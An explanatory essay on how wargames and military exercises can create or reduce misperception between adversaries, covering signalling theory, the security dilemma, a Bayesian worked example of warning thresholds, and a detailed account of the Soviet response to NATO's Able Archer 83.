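# How wargames and crisis exercises can cause or reduce misperception between adversaries

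## What wargames and exercises are and how they can be misread

Armed forces and governments rehearse wars and crises in peacetime, on a map, in a conference room or with thousands of troops in the open. *Deterrence and Restraint*, a statistical study of joint military exercises, finds that a new multinational exercise begins every 8.9 days on average. Rivals have to judge whether each one is training, a threat or the start of an attack. *Politische Dimensionen von Militärübungen und Manövern* (Heuser, 2018), drawing on a four-year international research project, concludes that observers often cannot tell whether an exercise is meant to deter, to practise a future invasion or to mask one that is about to begin. AI developers, the private companies that build the most capable AI models, now take part in crisis exercises with governments, and in 2026 some of their evaluations (tests of what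 a model can or will do) reached outside organisations.

### Types of exercise

NATO (2023) sorts its exercises into live exercises, command-post exercises and "exercise studies", which include map exercises, wargames, lectures and discussion groups. It helps to split exercise studies into games and discussions, which makes four types in all.

- A field exercise moves real troops, ships or aircraft. RIMPAC 2026, which the US Pacific Fleet led around Hawaii from 24 June to 31 July, involved 25,000 personnel, 40 surface ships, 5 submarines and 140 aircraft, by the figures Adam Lockyer gave that September in CIMSEC's *Training and Exercises* section (CIMSEC is the Center for International Maritime Security).
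- In a command-post exercise, headquarters exchange real messages about simulated forces. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, held one under the name Zapad-77 in 1977.
- In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict and see the consequences, and no real forces move. In 2014 and 2015 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran a series of games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states, which NATO's side lost quickly every time.
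- In a tabletop exercise, officials or company staff talk through their response to a scripted crisis. Desert Crossing, which US Central Command held in 1999, came close to this form: participants from civilian and defence agencies worked through what would follow the collapse of a regime after an American ground attack.

A wargame differs from a tabletop exercise in having an opponent. *Do Wargames Impact Deterrence?* (Appleget, Kline and Wirtz, 2018) uses game designer Peter Perla's definition, in which the decisions of players on opposing sides must affect events and be affected by them. In a tabletop exercise, a script largely determines events. In practice, people use the labels loosely. Appleget and his co-authors classify Desert Crossing as a wargame, and according to a Naval Postgraduate School page, a command-post exercise would also fit Perla's revised 2007 definition.

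### What an outsider can observe

A field exercise is hard to hide, and its organisers seldom want to. *Military Exercises as Geopolitical Messaging in the NATO-Russia Dynamic* (2018), an essay by a former US intelligence officer, lists the features that carry a message to outsiders: the exercise's location, the number of people involved, the countries that send them and the weapons they bring. Press releases and pictures of tanks and warships add to the message. NATO also publishes its annual exercise programme online and gives at least 42 days' notice of any exercise with more than 9,000 personnel.

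Observers can see all this and still not know why the troops are there. *Warning Intelligence* (1987), which draws on Cynthia Grabo's thirty years as a US warning analyst, sets out the questions that observers ask about a possible attacker. They ask whether units have left their home stations for forward positions, whether the military is requisitioning transport, how close supplies, aircraft, ships and missiles are to readiness, and whether security has tightened. During a large manoeuvre the answer to several of these questions is yes, just as it would be before an attack.

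A rival may also learn something from an exercise that has little to do with intent. On a Sunday in February 1932, US admiral Harry Yarnell brought two aircraft carriers towards Hawaii in radio silence and launched 152 planes in a mock attack on Pearl Harbor. Japanese observers were there by invitation. According to Appleget and colleagues, historians believe the observers' reports influenced a 1936 Japanese staff study, which suggested opening a war against the United States with a surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor.

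Outsiders can see much less of a command-post exercise. They may pick up heavier radio traffic between headquarters, or notice that ministers and senior commanders have cleared their schedules, but no forces move, so outsiders can't check their suspicions against troop positions. Espionage sometimes reveals more. The CIA obtained the Soviet military's top-secret critique of Zapad-77 the year after the exercise.

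A rival may learn nearly everything about a wargame or tabletop exercise, or nothing. RAND published the results of its Baltic games. The Japanese navy, by contrast, began testing its Pearl Harbor plan in games in mid-September 1941, and US intelligence never found out. In many other cases, rivals learn part of what happened through leaks or spies. Appleget and colleagues point out that a state could also deliberately leak news of a fake game, such as one built around a weapon it has no plans to develop, so that a rival wastes money on defences. The risk is that the state's own officers may be misled too.

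### Why states hold them

The first purpose of exercises is practice. NATO says it uses them to train forces that have already mastered the basics, test headquarters and procedures, and work on interoperability, the ability of forces with different languages, equipment and doctrine to fight together. Armies also use them to try out new weapons and tactics. Heuser and Simpson (2017), in *The missing political dimension of military exercises*, add alliance cohesion and defence diplomacy, and note that official policy has not kept up with the range of uses.

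Some exercises are held largely to win an argument at home. France's 1964 exercise Amor 64 pitted a guerrilla defence against a Soviet invasion. The defence was certain to fail, and the government used its failure to argue for French nuclear weapons. Such exercises can backfire. NATO held the air exercise Carte Blanche in 1955 to show that it needed better air defences. The exercise did show this, but its scenario assumed 1.7 million dead in the Frankfurt area. According to Heuser, it permanently turned many West Germans against nuclear weapons.

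States also hold exercises to reassure allies and deter rivals. The US-led Saber Strike series began in 2011 with about 2,000 personnel and initially focused on preparing Baltic troops for operations in places such as Afghanistan. By 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea, it had grown to 18,000 participants, who practised reinforcing allies in a crisis. Lockyer writes for CIMSEC that a good naval exercise shows opponents how, and how well, its participants would respond to a given move.

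For an exercise to deter a rival, the rival has to notice it and believe that the forces in it can really fight. But forces that can defend well can often attack too, so an exercise meant to deter may also frighten the rival. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own defence make the other side less secure. North Korea answered the US–South Korean exercise Ulchi Freedom Guardian in 2015 with a series of threats. Yet *Deterrence and Restraint* observes that NATO's yearly REFORGER exercises, which rehearsed moving American troops to Germany, never led to direct fighting with the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s. There is even less evidence about the effects of wargames. Appleget and colleagues looked for a case in which a wargame had deterred a specific act and found no clear evidence of one.

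### Four errors

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, used "misperception" broadly to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react. For exercises, the main concern is a false belief about an adversary's intentions or actions. A worry that comes to nothing is not always a misperception. Jervis noted that a leader who thinks an event is 90 percent likely has not been proved wrong when it fails to happen once. Similarly, a general who sees a one-in-ten chance that manoeuvres across the border are cover for an invasion may take precautions, see the troops go home, and still have judged the odds correctly.

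The error that gets the most attention is the false alarm, in which a rival mistakes an exercise, a test or an accident for an attack or preparation for one. In January 1987 Pakistan's government considered going to war because it feared that Brasstacks, an Indian exercise with 150,000 soldiers, was the prelude to an invasion. NATO's Able Archer 83, a rehearsal of nuclear command procedures, is the best-known suspected case. Russia's Zapad 2017 caused milder alarm among Western commentators, some of whom thought it was cover for an invasion of Poland and the Baltic states, which did not happen.

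In a missed attack, a rival mistakes real preparations, or a real attack, for an exercise. Attackers can easily encourage this mistake by describing deployments as exercises. Grabo counted this among the "simple and obvious ruses" that may lull suspicion, and she warned that such tricks can succeed again even against an adversary who knows them. Exercises can also divert attention. In Heuser's account, the seizure of Crimea in 2014 surprised Western governments partly because they were watching Russian exercises for signs of an invasion of Ukraine from another direction.

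People inside an organisation can confuse a drill with reality even when no rival is involved. Staff may take a simulated message for a genuine warning, or assume that a genuine warning is part of the drill. In an extreme case, during the Soviet exercise Snezhok in September 1954, 45,000 soldiers marched through the blast area of a real 40-kiloton nuclear bomb because their superiors had told them the explosion was simulated. Unlike most such confusions, this one was caused by a deliberate lie, but it illustrates how little participants may be able to check.

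Lastly, players can leave a game with a false picture of the adversary. Their compatriots usually play the enemy and are prone to what Grabo called mirror-imaging, the assumption that the other side will behave as one's own side would. Washingtonian magazine reported that the planners of Millennium Challenge 2002, a US wargame, had never anticipated that the enemy team would act so differently from themselves. The surprise was useful because an enemy team that acted as they expected would have left their assumptions in place and perhaps strengthened them.

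Exercises can also give participants a false picture of how crises unfold. Prathap Latchmanan, in RUSI's *What Joint Exercises Assume About How Crises Behave* (October 2026), argues that joint exercises rest on the assumption that crises come one at a time, are easy to recognise and end on schedule. By contrast, Mandel, in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, examined whether games between teams representing governments could correct distorted perceptions. Whether games correct misperceptions more often than they create them is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on who plays the other side.

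### Why fewer false alarms can mean more missed attacks

A government watching a neighbour's exercise has to decide how much evidence of an attack it needs before it mobilises. If it mobilises whenever troops mass near the border, it will seldom be caught unprepared, but it will mobilise against many exercises. If it waits until troops cross the border, it will never mobilise against an exercise, but it will be unprepared for every real attack. Most governments set their threshold somewhere in between. With the same evidence, a government can reduce false alarms only by accepting a greater risk of missing an attack.

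The best threshold for issuing a warning depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm a false alarm or a missed attack would do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an analyst who can alert a leader now or wait for more signals, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. In its reconstruction, the probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but the consequences were bad enough that weighing the two together could have given decision-makers valuable information. Grabo argued that even a 10 per cent chance of a Japanese strike in December 1941 would probably have been reason enough to disperse the fleet. She did not think analysts should always assume the worst, because a service that did so would soon lose its credibility.

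False alarms can lead to missed attacks by making later warnings less credible. In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Warnings that were correct when informants gave them therefore looked false, and neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces before the attack on 10 May 1940. Repeated exercises can have the same effect. Each time the troops go home after an exercise, observers have a reason to stay calm about the next one. This reduces false alarms, but it also helps an attacker who wants to use an exercise as cover.

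*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that leaders who count on receiving unmistakable warning put themselves in danger. Acting early is also risky, because a large mobilisation may deter an undecided adversary or provoke it into striking first. Governments can take intermediate steps, such as cancelling leave or asking the other side for an explanation. For related reasons, *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) objects to sorting warnings simply into successes and failures.

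The choice is hardest when there is little time. The economist Thomas Schelling described the nuclear version in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). A country that can launch its missiles within fifteen minutes of a warning must choose between launching them, which could start a war over a false alarm, and holding them, which could lose them all if the alarm is real. His remedy was forces that can survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines or in hardened silos. Their owner can wait for better evidence, and a rival who knows this has less reason to rush. Better evidence also makes the choice easier, for instance from inspectors who can see whether troops on manoeuvre carry the ammunition and supplies for a real campaign.

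### Kinds of evidence

Research on these errors draws on several kinds of evidence, each with a weakness of its own.

- Theory explains why a reasonable observer might misread an exercise, but it cannot show how often observers do.
- Declassified case histories follow leaders' reasoning closely, yet a state's real intentions may stay unknowable even when all the records are open, as Jervis cautioned.
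- Accident reports describe real false alarms, but they suffer from what the political scientist Scott Sagan, whom a Hudson Institute study cites, called "the catch 22 of close calls": an alarm that ended safely may show that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed.
- Statistical studies compare many exercises at once, but states may exercise more when relations are already bad, so an exercise and a later clash can share a cause.
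- Experiments let researchers change one feature of a crisis at a time, but their players carry none of a real leader's responsibility.
- The record of notification agreements shows which exercises states announced and opened to inspection, but a false alarm that such an agreement prevented leaves no trace.
- Reports from exercises and tests that involve AI developers are recent and few, and they often come from the organisers or the companies themselves.

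## What an exercise can tell an adversary about intent

Observers can count a government's tanks and ships but have to infer what it means to do with them. Political scientists have several theories of how states make these inferences and how they get them wrong. The theories mostly concern threats and arms build-ups, but they apply to exercises with little change.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis divided the evidence about a state's intentions into signals and indices. In a short profile, *Robert Jervis*, Snyder describes signals as expressions of intent that a state can make "on the cheap", and indices as behaviour too costly, or too basic to what the state is, to fake. A ministry's statement that an exercise is routine is a signal, since a government planning an invasion would say the same.

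*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) lists steps that are stronger evidence of a planned attack because armies rarely take them otherwise. They include posting interpreters and prisoner interrogators to front-line units, laying mines in sea approaches, and releasing nuclear or chemical weapons to field commanders. The book also recommends watching medical supplies, because an army at war needs far more drugs, field hospitals and blood than an army in training. A genuine exercise, by contrast, ties up troops and supplies, which leaves an army less ready to fight for a while. In a real alert, armies usually cancel routine training and recall units to their bases, so a sudden halt in training can be more worrying than a busy training season.

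The size of an exercise is hard to interpret. Grabo thought a build-up well beyond what the defence of an area requires was often the best single sign of aggressive intent. But some states assemble forces on that scale for training every year, so observers also have to compare an exercise with the same state's earlier ones.

A determined attacker can fake some indices too. Units can move in radio silence while their home garrisons keep up normal radio traffic. During the Korean War, the United States planned a fake amphibious landing, the Kojo feint, and told only the most senior commanders that it was a bluff. The officers directing the naval bombardment and carrier strikes prepared for a real landing, so a spy on their staffs would have reported that a real landing was coming.

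### What the cost of an exercise reveals

Later theorists call much the same things "cheap talk" and "costly signals". *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. He can sink costs by incurring them up front, for example by mobilising troops. He can also tie his own hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish him for breaking. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s.

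A large exercise costs money that the state cannot recover. Lockyer argued in CIMSEC that major naval exercises send a strong signal because they are rare and expensive, and that they show what the organiser regards as its main strategic challenges. However, the expense reveals intent only if states with one intention would pay it and states with another would not. A government that only wants to train its army will pay for a large exercise, and so will one that plans to invade, since the exercise moves its troops into position and an invasion would cost far more anyway. A rival therefore learns that the state can move and supply a large force, but learns much less about whether it will invade.

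Fearon's theory also deals mainly with leaders who want a rival to believe that they would fight. A government holding a routine exercise often needs the rival to believe that it will not attack, at least for the next few weeks. The most useful measures for this are ones that burden an attacker more than an honest state. Leaving ammunition in its depots or letting foreign officers watch does little harm to training, but either would spoil a surprise attack. Holding the exercise far from the rival also helps. Lockyer notes that the original RIMPAC exercises took place around Hawaii, far enough from the Soviet Union not to be provocative.

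A public promise to send the troops home by a certain date constrains a leader less, because a leader willing to start a war will probably accept the embarrassment of breaking it. Exercises near a border send a signal, but they also put forces where they can fight. Even a rival who trusts the current leaders may worry about what those forces could do if the leaders changed their minds.

Statements can reveal intent even when a state gives up nothing by making them. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) models negotiations in which a threat may damage the states' relationship beyond the issue in dispute. This gives less determined states a reason not to bluff, so an explicit threat during an exercise deserves some attention. The absence of threats is weaker evidence of intent, because a state planning a surprise attack has good reason to sound friendly. Soviet officials became almost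 cordial towards Japan's ambassador while their army was preparing to attack Japanese forces in Manchuria in August 1945.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz wrote about the security dilemma in 1950, and Jervis later worked out when it is severe and when it is mild. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis gave the example of Britain, which could not keep a navy large enough to protect its shipping without threatening every country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off.

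In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether observers can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. If they can, the dilemma almost disappears. An exercise in which armoured divisions cross rivers can turn into an invasion more easily than one in which troops man fortifications, even if the divisions are practising a counter-attack. Jervis thought that weapons and strategies that depend on surprise were almost always offensive. By that reasoning, a snap exercise, called without advance notice to the troops involved, should worry neighbours more than a scheduled one, because it rehearses a sudden start. But even plainly defensive forces can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

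Governments pay special attention to acts that a peaceful state seems to have no reason to take. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. His suspicion was correct, but Jervis warned that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

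A state that assumes its rival knows its exercises are defensive may misread the rival's reaction. When a senator suggested in 1949 that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and quoted the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. A government that thinks this way about its exercises will treat a neighbour's protest as a sign of bad intentions and may respond with more exercises. According to Snyder's summary of Jervis's 1976 book on misperception, leaders also tend to overestimate how far a rival intends the harm it causes and underestimate how far the rival is reacting to them, which makes the problem worse.

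Not every alarming exercise is defensive. Jervis thought that British leaders misjudged Hitler partly because their views on how the First World War had started made them too ready to see an aggressor as a state with limited grievances.

### A worked example

How much an exercise should change an observer's estimate of the risk of attack depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an observation is if an attack is coming than if it is not. An observation that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate, however menacing it looks.

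In the early 1960s, Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* examined 28 of the 123 warning signs that the US National Indications Center used to watch the Soviet bloc, including abnormally large manoeuvres. Five experienced judges scored each sign from −2 to +2 for how well it fitted each of seven explanations, which ranged from a surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A sign with the same score under two explanations could not help distinguish between them. The judges agreed closely on many signs and hardly at all on others, although some disagreements disappeared once they settled what the explanations meant. Their scores were opinions, because there were too few Soviet attacks to calculate how often each sign preceded one.

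To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a government believes there is a 1% chance that its neighbour will attack in the coming month. The neighbour then begins a large exercise, which would happen before 90% of attacks but also in 30% of months without an attack. In 10,000 such months there would be 100 attacks, 90 of them preceded by an exercise, and 9,900 months without an attack, 2,970 of them with an exercise. Only 90 of the 3,060 exercises, or about 3%, would precede an attack.

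The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 99. Next, the government learns that the neighbour's medical units are stockpiling blood, which is ten times as likely before an attack as otherwise. The odds become 30 to 99, or about 23%. The last two rows of the table show alternative ways the neighbour might try to calm things down from there.

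| Observation | Probability if an attack is coming | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large exercise | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3% |
| Unusual stocks of blood | 50% | 5% | 10 | 23% |
| Either: the neighbour gave advance notice | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 16% |
| Or: the neighbour admits observers | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 4% |

Advance notice lowers the chance of an attack only from 23% to 16%, because an attacker can give notice almost as easily as anyone else. Admitting observers lowers it to 4%, because few attackers would risk letting foreign officers look around. Treaties on notice and observers rely on the same difference in what attackers and others are willing to do. Jervis similarly thought inspection could relieve immediate fears and warn of danger, but could not guarantee that a state would stay peaceful.

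Failing to give notice changes the estimated chance of attack more than giving it does. In the example, 40% of attackers give no notice, compared with 5% of states running routine exercises. That is a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the chance of attack from 23% to 71%. A refusal to admit observers would raise it from 23% to 58%. A state that normally gives notice and forgets once can therefore cause far more alarm than all its earlier notices prevented.

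Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, among states that are about to attack, those that hold an exercise are no more likely than the others to stockpile blood, and the same is true among states that are not about to attack. Real observations often break this rule. Suppose the government also notices field hospitals moving forward, and gives this a ratio of 10 as well. Treated as independent evidence, it would raise the chance of attack from 23% to 75%. But if a single order to the medical service always produces both the blood and the hospitals, the second report adds nothing, and the chance is still 23%. Analysts who receive many reports of the same activity can easily become too confident this way.

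### When to act

Whether a government should mobilise depends on the harm each possible mistake would cause, as well as on the probability of attack. Let F be the loss from mobilising against what turns out to be an exercise, and M the additional loss from failing to mobilise before a real attack. If the probability of attack is p, waiting has an expected loss of p × M, and mobilising has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. Mobilising is better when p is greater than F / (F + M).

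If a missed attack would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The government should then wait when it sees the exercise (3%) and mobilise when it learns about the blood (23%). It should still mobilise if it had advance notice (16%), but not if observers were admitted. If a missed attack would be only three times as bad, the threshold would be 25%, and the government should wait even after learning about the blood.

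Schelling's point about missiles that can survive a surprise attack also applies to countries, and it helps explain why their thresholds differ. In Jervis's example, Britain after the Napoleonic Wars was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. States also have more reason to wait when a needless war or a lost chance to cooperate would do them great harm.

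In present-day North Korea, the threshold may be very low. According to *Tensions on the Peninsula* (Taylor, 2024), the government now says its forces may launch a nuclear strike automatically if its leadership is in danger. Observers take this to include signs of an imminent attack, whereas a 2013 law provided only for retaliation. A government that expects to lose its leaders in the opening minutes of a war will set M very high, so a small probability of attack may be enough to make it act.

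If mobilising might provoke the neighbour into striking first, F should also include the expected harm from that war, which raises the threshold, sometimes by a lot.

### How repetition dulls warning

Suppose the neighbour in the example starts holding large exercises in 90% of quiet months instead of 30%. An exercise is then no more likely before an attack than at any other time, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of attack stays at 1% when one begins. The blood stocks would now raise that chance only to about 9%, right at the threshold for acting. If the neighbour also stockpiles blood in every exercise, the likelihood ratio of the blood stocks falls to 1 as well, and the observer has no reason for alarm right up to the attack.

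An observer who relaxes in these circumstances is reasoning correctly, because nearly all the exercises are harmless. An attacker can therefore exploit repetition, as Egypt did before it attacked Israel in October 1973. Knowing about this tactic helps the observer little. Even if the observer becomes certain that any attack will start under cover of an exercise, the likelihood ratio rises only from 1 to 1.1, since almost every month without an attack has an exercise too. The observer has to look for steps the neighbour has not yet made routine. Calling up reservists or taking trucks from civilian firms is expensive to repeat every month, so these steps are likely to keep more of their value as evidence.

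Warnings can also lose their effect when the evidence has not weakened. Grabo describes how US intelligence noticed North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars in Laos in the autumn of 1969. Its assessments forecast a major offensive eight weeks in a row. It then dropped the forecast, which analysts still believed, because readers had begun to question it when no offensive came. Analysts renewed the warning in mid-January, and the offensive began in mid-February, four months after the first forecast.

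In 1968, US intelligence judged that Soviet forces were ready to invade Czechoslovakia by about 1 August. When they did not invade and the Soviet and Czechoslovak governments reached a tentative political agreement, US assessments put less stress on the danger, even though the Soviet supply build-up continued. The invasion began on the night of 20 August. Grabo concluded that analysts can often tell whether a state is preparing to attack but can seldom tell when. A few weeks without an attack are therefore weak evidence of peace if preparations continue.

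### Fixed beliefs and deliberate ambiguity

The worked example assumes that the observer starts with a sensible estimate and updates it fairly, but the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. After seeing the same exercise and the same stocks of blood, an observer who began at 0.1% would reach 3%, one who began at 1% would reach 23%, and one who began at 10% would reach 77%. An observer who considers an attack impossible starts at zero and stays there whatever the evidence. Grabo quotes a colleague who said from experience that analysts who cannot imagine an attack will not accept any activity as preparation for one.

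People may also bend the evidence to fit what they already believe. According to Snyder, the central message of Jervis's 1976 book is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. An observer who is certain that a neighbour is hostile can treat advance notice of an exercise as a trick and a lack of notice as proof of hostility. Grabo also saw the opposite error, in which some analysts took a continued build-up, a strong sign of attack, as a sign of peace. They argued that an army that already had more than enough force to attack would keep building up only if it was bluffing.

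Yarhi-Milo proposes that personal biases and organisational interests influence which indicators observers find credible. If this is right, political leaders and intelligence agencies may draw different conclusions from the same exercise. A costly signal could also fail because the people it was meant to reassure were paying attention to something else, a possibility that signalling theory overlooks.

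Theories of signalling do a poor job of explaining exercises that a government does not want its rival to understand. The government may hope that uncertainty will deter the rival or keep the rival's forces tied down. It may also have ordered the exercise before deciding whether to attack, in which case there is no intention yet for even a perfect spy to discover.

Other exercises are ambiguous because they have several audiences. In Korea, according to Taylor, the United States and its allies use military activities both to deter the North and to reassure their own publics. US officials say they schedule these activities well in advance, not in response to particular North Korean acts. But media reports often describe them as responses, and sometimes they have been. In 2017, for example, American and South Korean forces held an exercise in response to a North Korean intercontinental missile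 test. North Korea therefore has some reason to doubt the official explanation even when it is true.

Taylor recommends that the allies keep to a regular schedule, explain each exercise before and after it, and stop responding militarily to provocations that pose no immediate threat. In the worked example, a regular schedule makes an exercise as likely in a quiet month as in a crisis, so its timing no longer gives North Korea a reason for alarm. The allies could no longer use the timing of exercises as a warning, but Taylor considers this a small loss because she finds little evidence that such military responses reassure the public in South Korea or Japan.

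## The Soviet response to NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise

NATO held its Able Archer exercise every autumn, and the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services knew it well. Yet *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the White House, found that Soviet forces responded to the November 1983 exercise with measures that US intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. It is well established that Soviet forces raised their readiness, but accounts of the episode often merge this with two less certain claims. Historians dispute whether some Soviet leaders feared an attack under cover of the exercise, and there is little evidence that war was close.

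### The setting in 1983

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group, published his words from Ukraine's KGB archive. The effort to detect these preparations became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad a directive listing 20 tasks, including finding out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Headquarters warned that an attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres or training.

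Some of these signs were worth watching, but the reporting rules made them hard to interpret. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that stations had to pass on alarming information even when their officers doubted it. Moscow could therefore mistake reports prompted by its own fears for confirmation of them.

Historians disagree about how much RYAN mattered by the time of the exercise. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that RYAN was still a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. The Warsaw Pact services did not settle its final list of 292 indicators until 1986, and Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, thought it a waste of time. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that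 the "central and fundamental decisions" about it still lay ahead. But according to the National Security Archive, he also told Wolf that some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks, so the KGB was collecting warning signs before it had agreed on how to weigh them.

The United States was also about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Washington gave their range as 1,800 kilometres, but Soviet specialists estimated 2,500, which would have put Moscow within reach. Andropov, who had become Soviet leader in November 1982, told a West German politician that the missiles could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. Such a short warning time gave Moscow a reason to act on weaker evidence of an attack.

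Several incidents that year raised tensions further. In April, US Navy aircraft on a mock bombing run flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet commanders believed it was a spy plane. An internal history by the US National Security Agency argued that after the April overflight, Soviet commanders could not let another intrusion pass.

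### What the exercise rehearsed

Able Archer 83 was the last part of Autumn Forge, a months-long series of NATO exercises. During an earlier part, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war.

The National Security Archive (2016) published NATO's summary of the scenario. "Orange", the stand-in for the Warsaw Pact, invaded Yugoslavia, then Finland, Norway and Greece. By 4 November it had also invaded West Germany, and on 6 November it used chemical weapons. On 8 November NATO's commanders asked political leaders for permission to make limited nuclear strikes against cities in Eastern Europe, and the commanders simulated those strikes the next day. Orange kept advancing, so the commanders asked for a larger strike, which they simulated on 11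 November, and the exercise ended.

Several features of Able Archer were new in 1983. According to a British intelligence report from March 1984, reproduced by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for going to nuclear war. In earlier years the simulated forces had been at General Alert from the start. This time, messages sent before the exercise moved them from normal readiness through each stage of alert, as would happen in a real crisis. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists other new features: commanders moved to an alternate war headquarters, some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and staff several times called B-52 bomber flights "strikes" over the radio.

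Changes like these made a familiar exercise less familiar, and some of them resembled what the KGB had told its officers to look for.

The White House removed one likely source of alarm by keeping President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise, to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. Miles found no sign in Margaret Thatcher's diary that the British prime minister took part, although some authors have claimed she did. She spent two of the five main days in Bonn. Soviet intelligence was watching for unusual behaviour by Western leaders, so their ordinary schedules should have been mildly reassuring.

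Sources disagree even on the dates of Able Archer 83. British intelligence gave them as 2–11 November, while *Countdown to declassification* (Jones, 2013) gives 7–11 November. In a letter reprinted as Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), Jones defended the later start by citing a US Air Force report written after the exercise. The difference matters because the Soviet alert began on the evening of 2 November. If NATO sent the preliminary messages several days before the main exercise, they may explain the difference in dates.

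### What Soviet forces did

The most detailed evidence comes from Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. His *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989) describes an intercept report he read on the morning of 5 November. It showed that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three nights earlier, with extra staff in their command posts around the clock. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order covered the whole Soviet force in East Germany, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

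One squadron, at Neuruppin, asked to leave off a jamming pod because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never carried before, and that this was therefore a real war load. A second intercept report, which reached Perroots only in December, described an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

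Jones and Hoffman (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* that the aircraft in East Germany carried nuclear bombs. Perroots's account does not go quite that far, because his analysts inferred a war load in East Germany, and the explicit reference to nuclear weapons concerns Poland.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recorded other Soviet measures in a report that Jones and colleagues quote. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence flights over northern seas, significantly more than during earlier exercises. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet forces suspended all other military flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

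Soviet officers have confirmed part of this. Viktor Yesin, who oversaw medium-range missiles at Strategic Rocket Forces headquarters, recalled that his and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert". Even Miles, the leading sceptic, accepts that air bases and some missile sites increased their readiness. He argues that this was normal when the other side held a huge exercise, and cites a missile officer who remembered commanders attributing the alert to the 7 November holiday, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then second-ranking officer of the Soviet General Staff, said there was no general military alert.

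### Why Perroots did not respond in kind

Perroots told General Billy Minter, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe, about the alert in East Germany, and Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of their own forces. Perroots advised him to keep watching, because there was too little evidence to justify a real alert. American bases were already simulating an alert as part of the exercise. A real one would have put armed aircraft on the runways while NATO's messages described the alliance moving toward war.

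The table sets the exercise beside the Soviet measures and what American officers knew of them.

| Date in 1983 | Exercise | Soviet forces | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Start date in the British account | Alert begins in East Germany | No report yet |
| 4–5 November | Orange invades West Germany in the scenario | Most military flights have stopped | Intercept report reaches Perroots, who advises against a real alert |
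| 7 November | Main exercise begins | Revolution holiday | Analysts have not noticed the halt in flights |
| 9 November | First simulated nuclear strikes | Alert ends, according to Miles | Photographs show armed fighters, and analysts raise a warning |
| 11 November | Final simulated strike | Flights have resumed | Exercise ends without a US alert |
| 2 December | | | Intercept report describes nuclear preparations in Poland |

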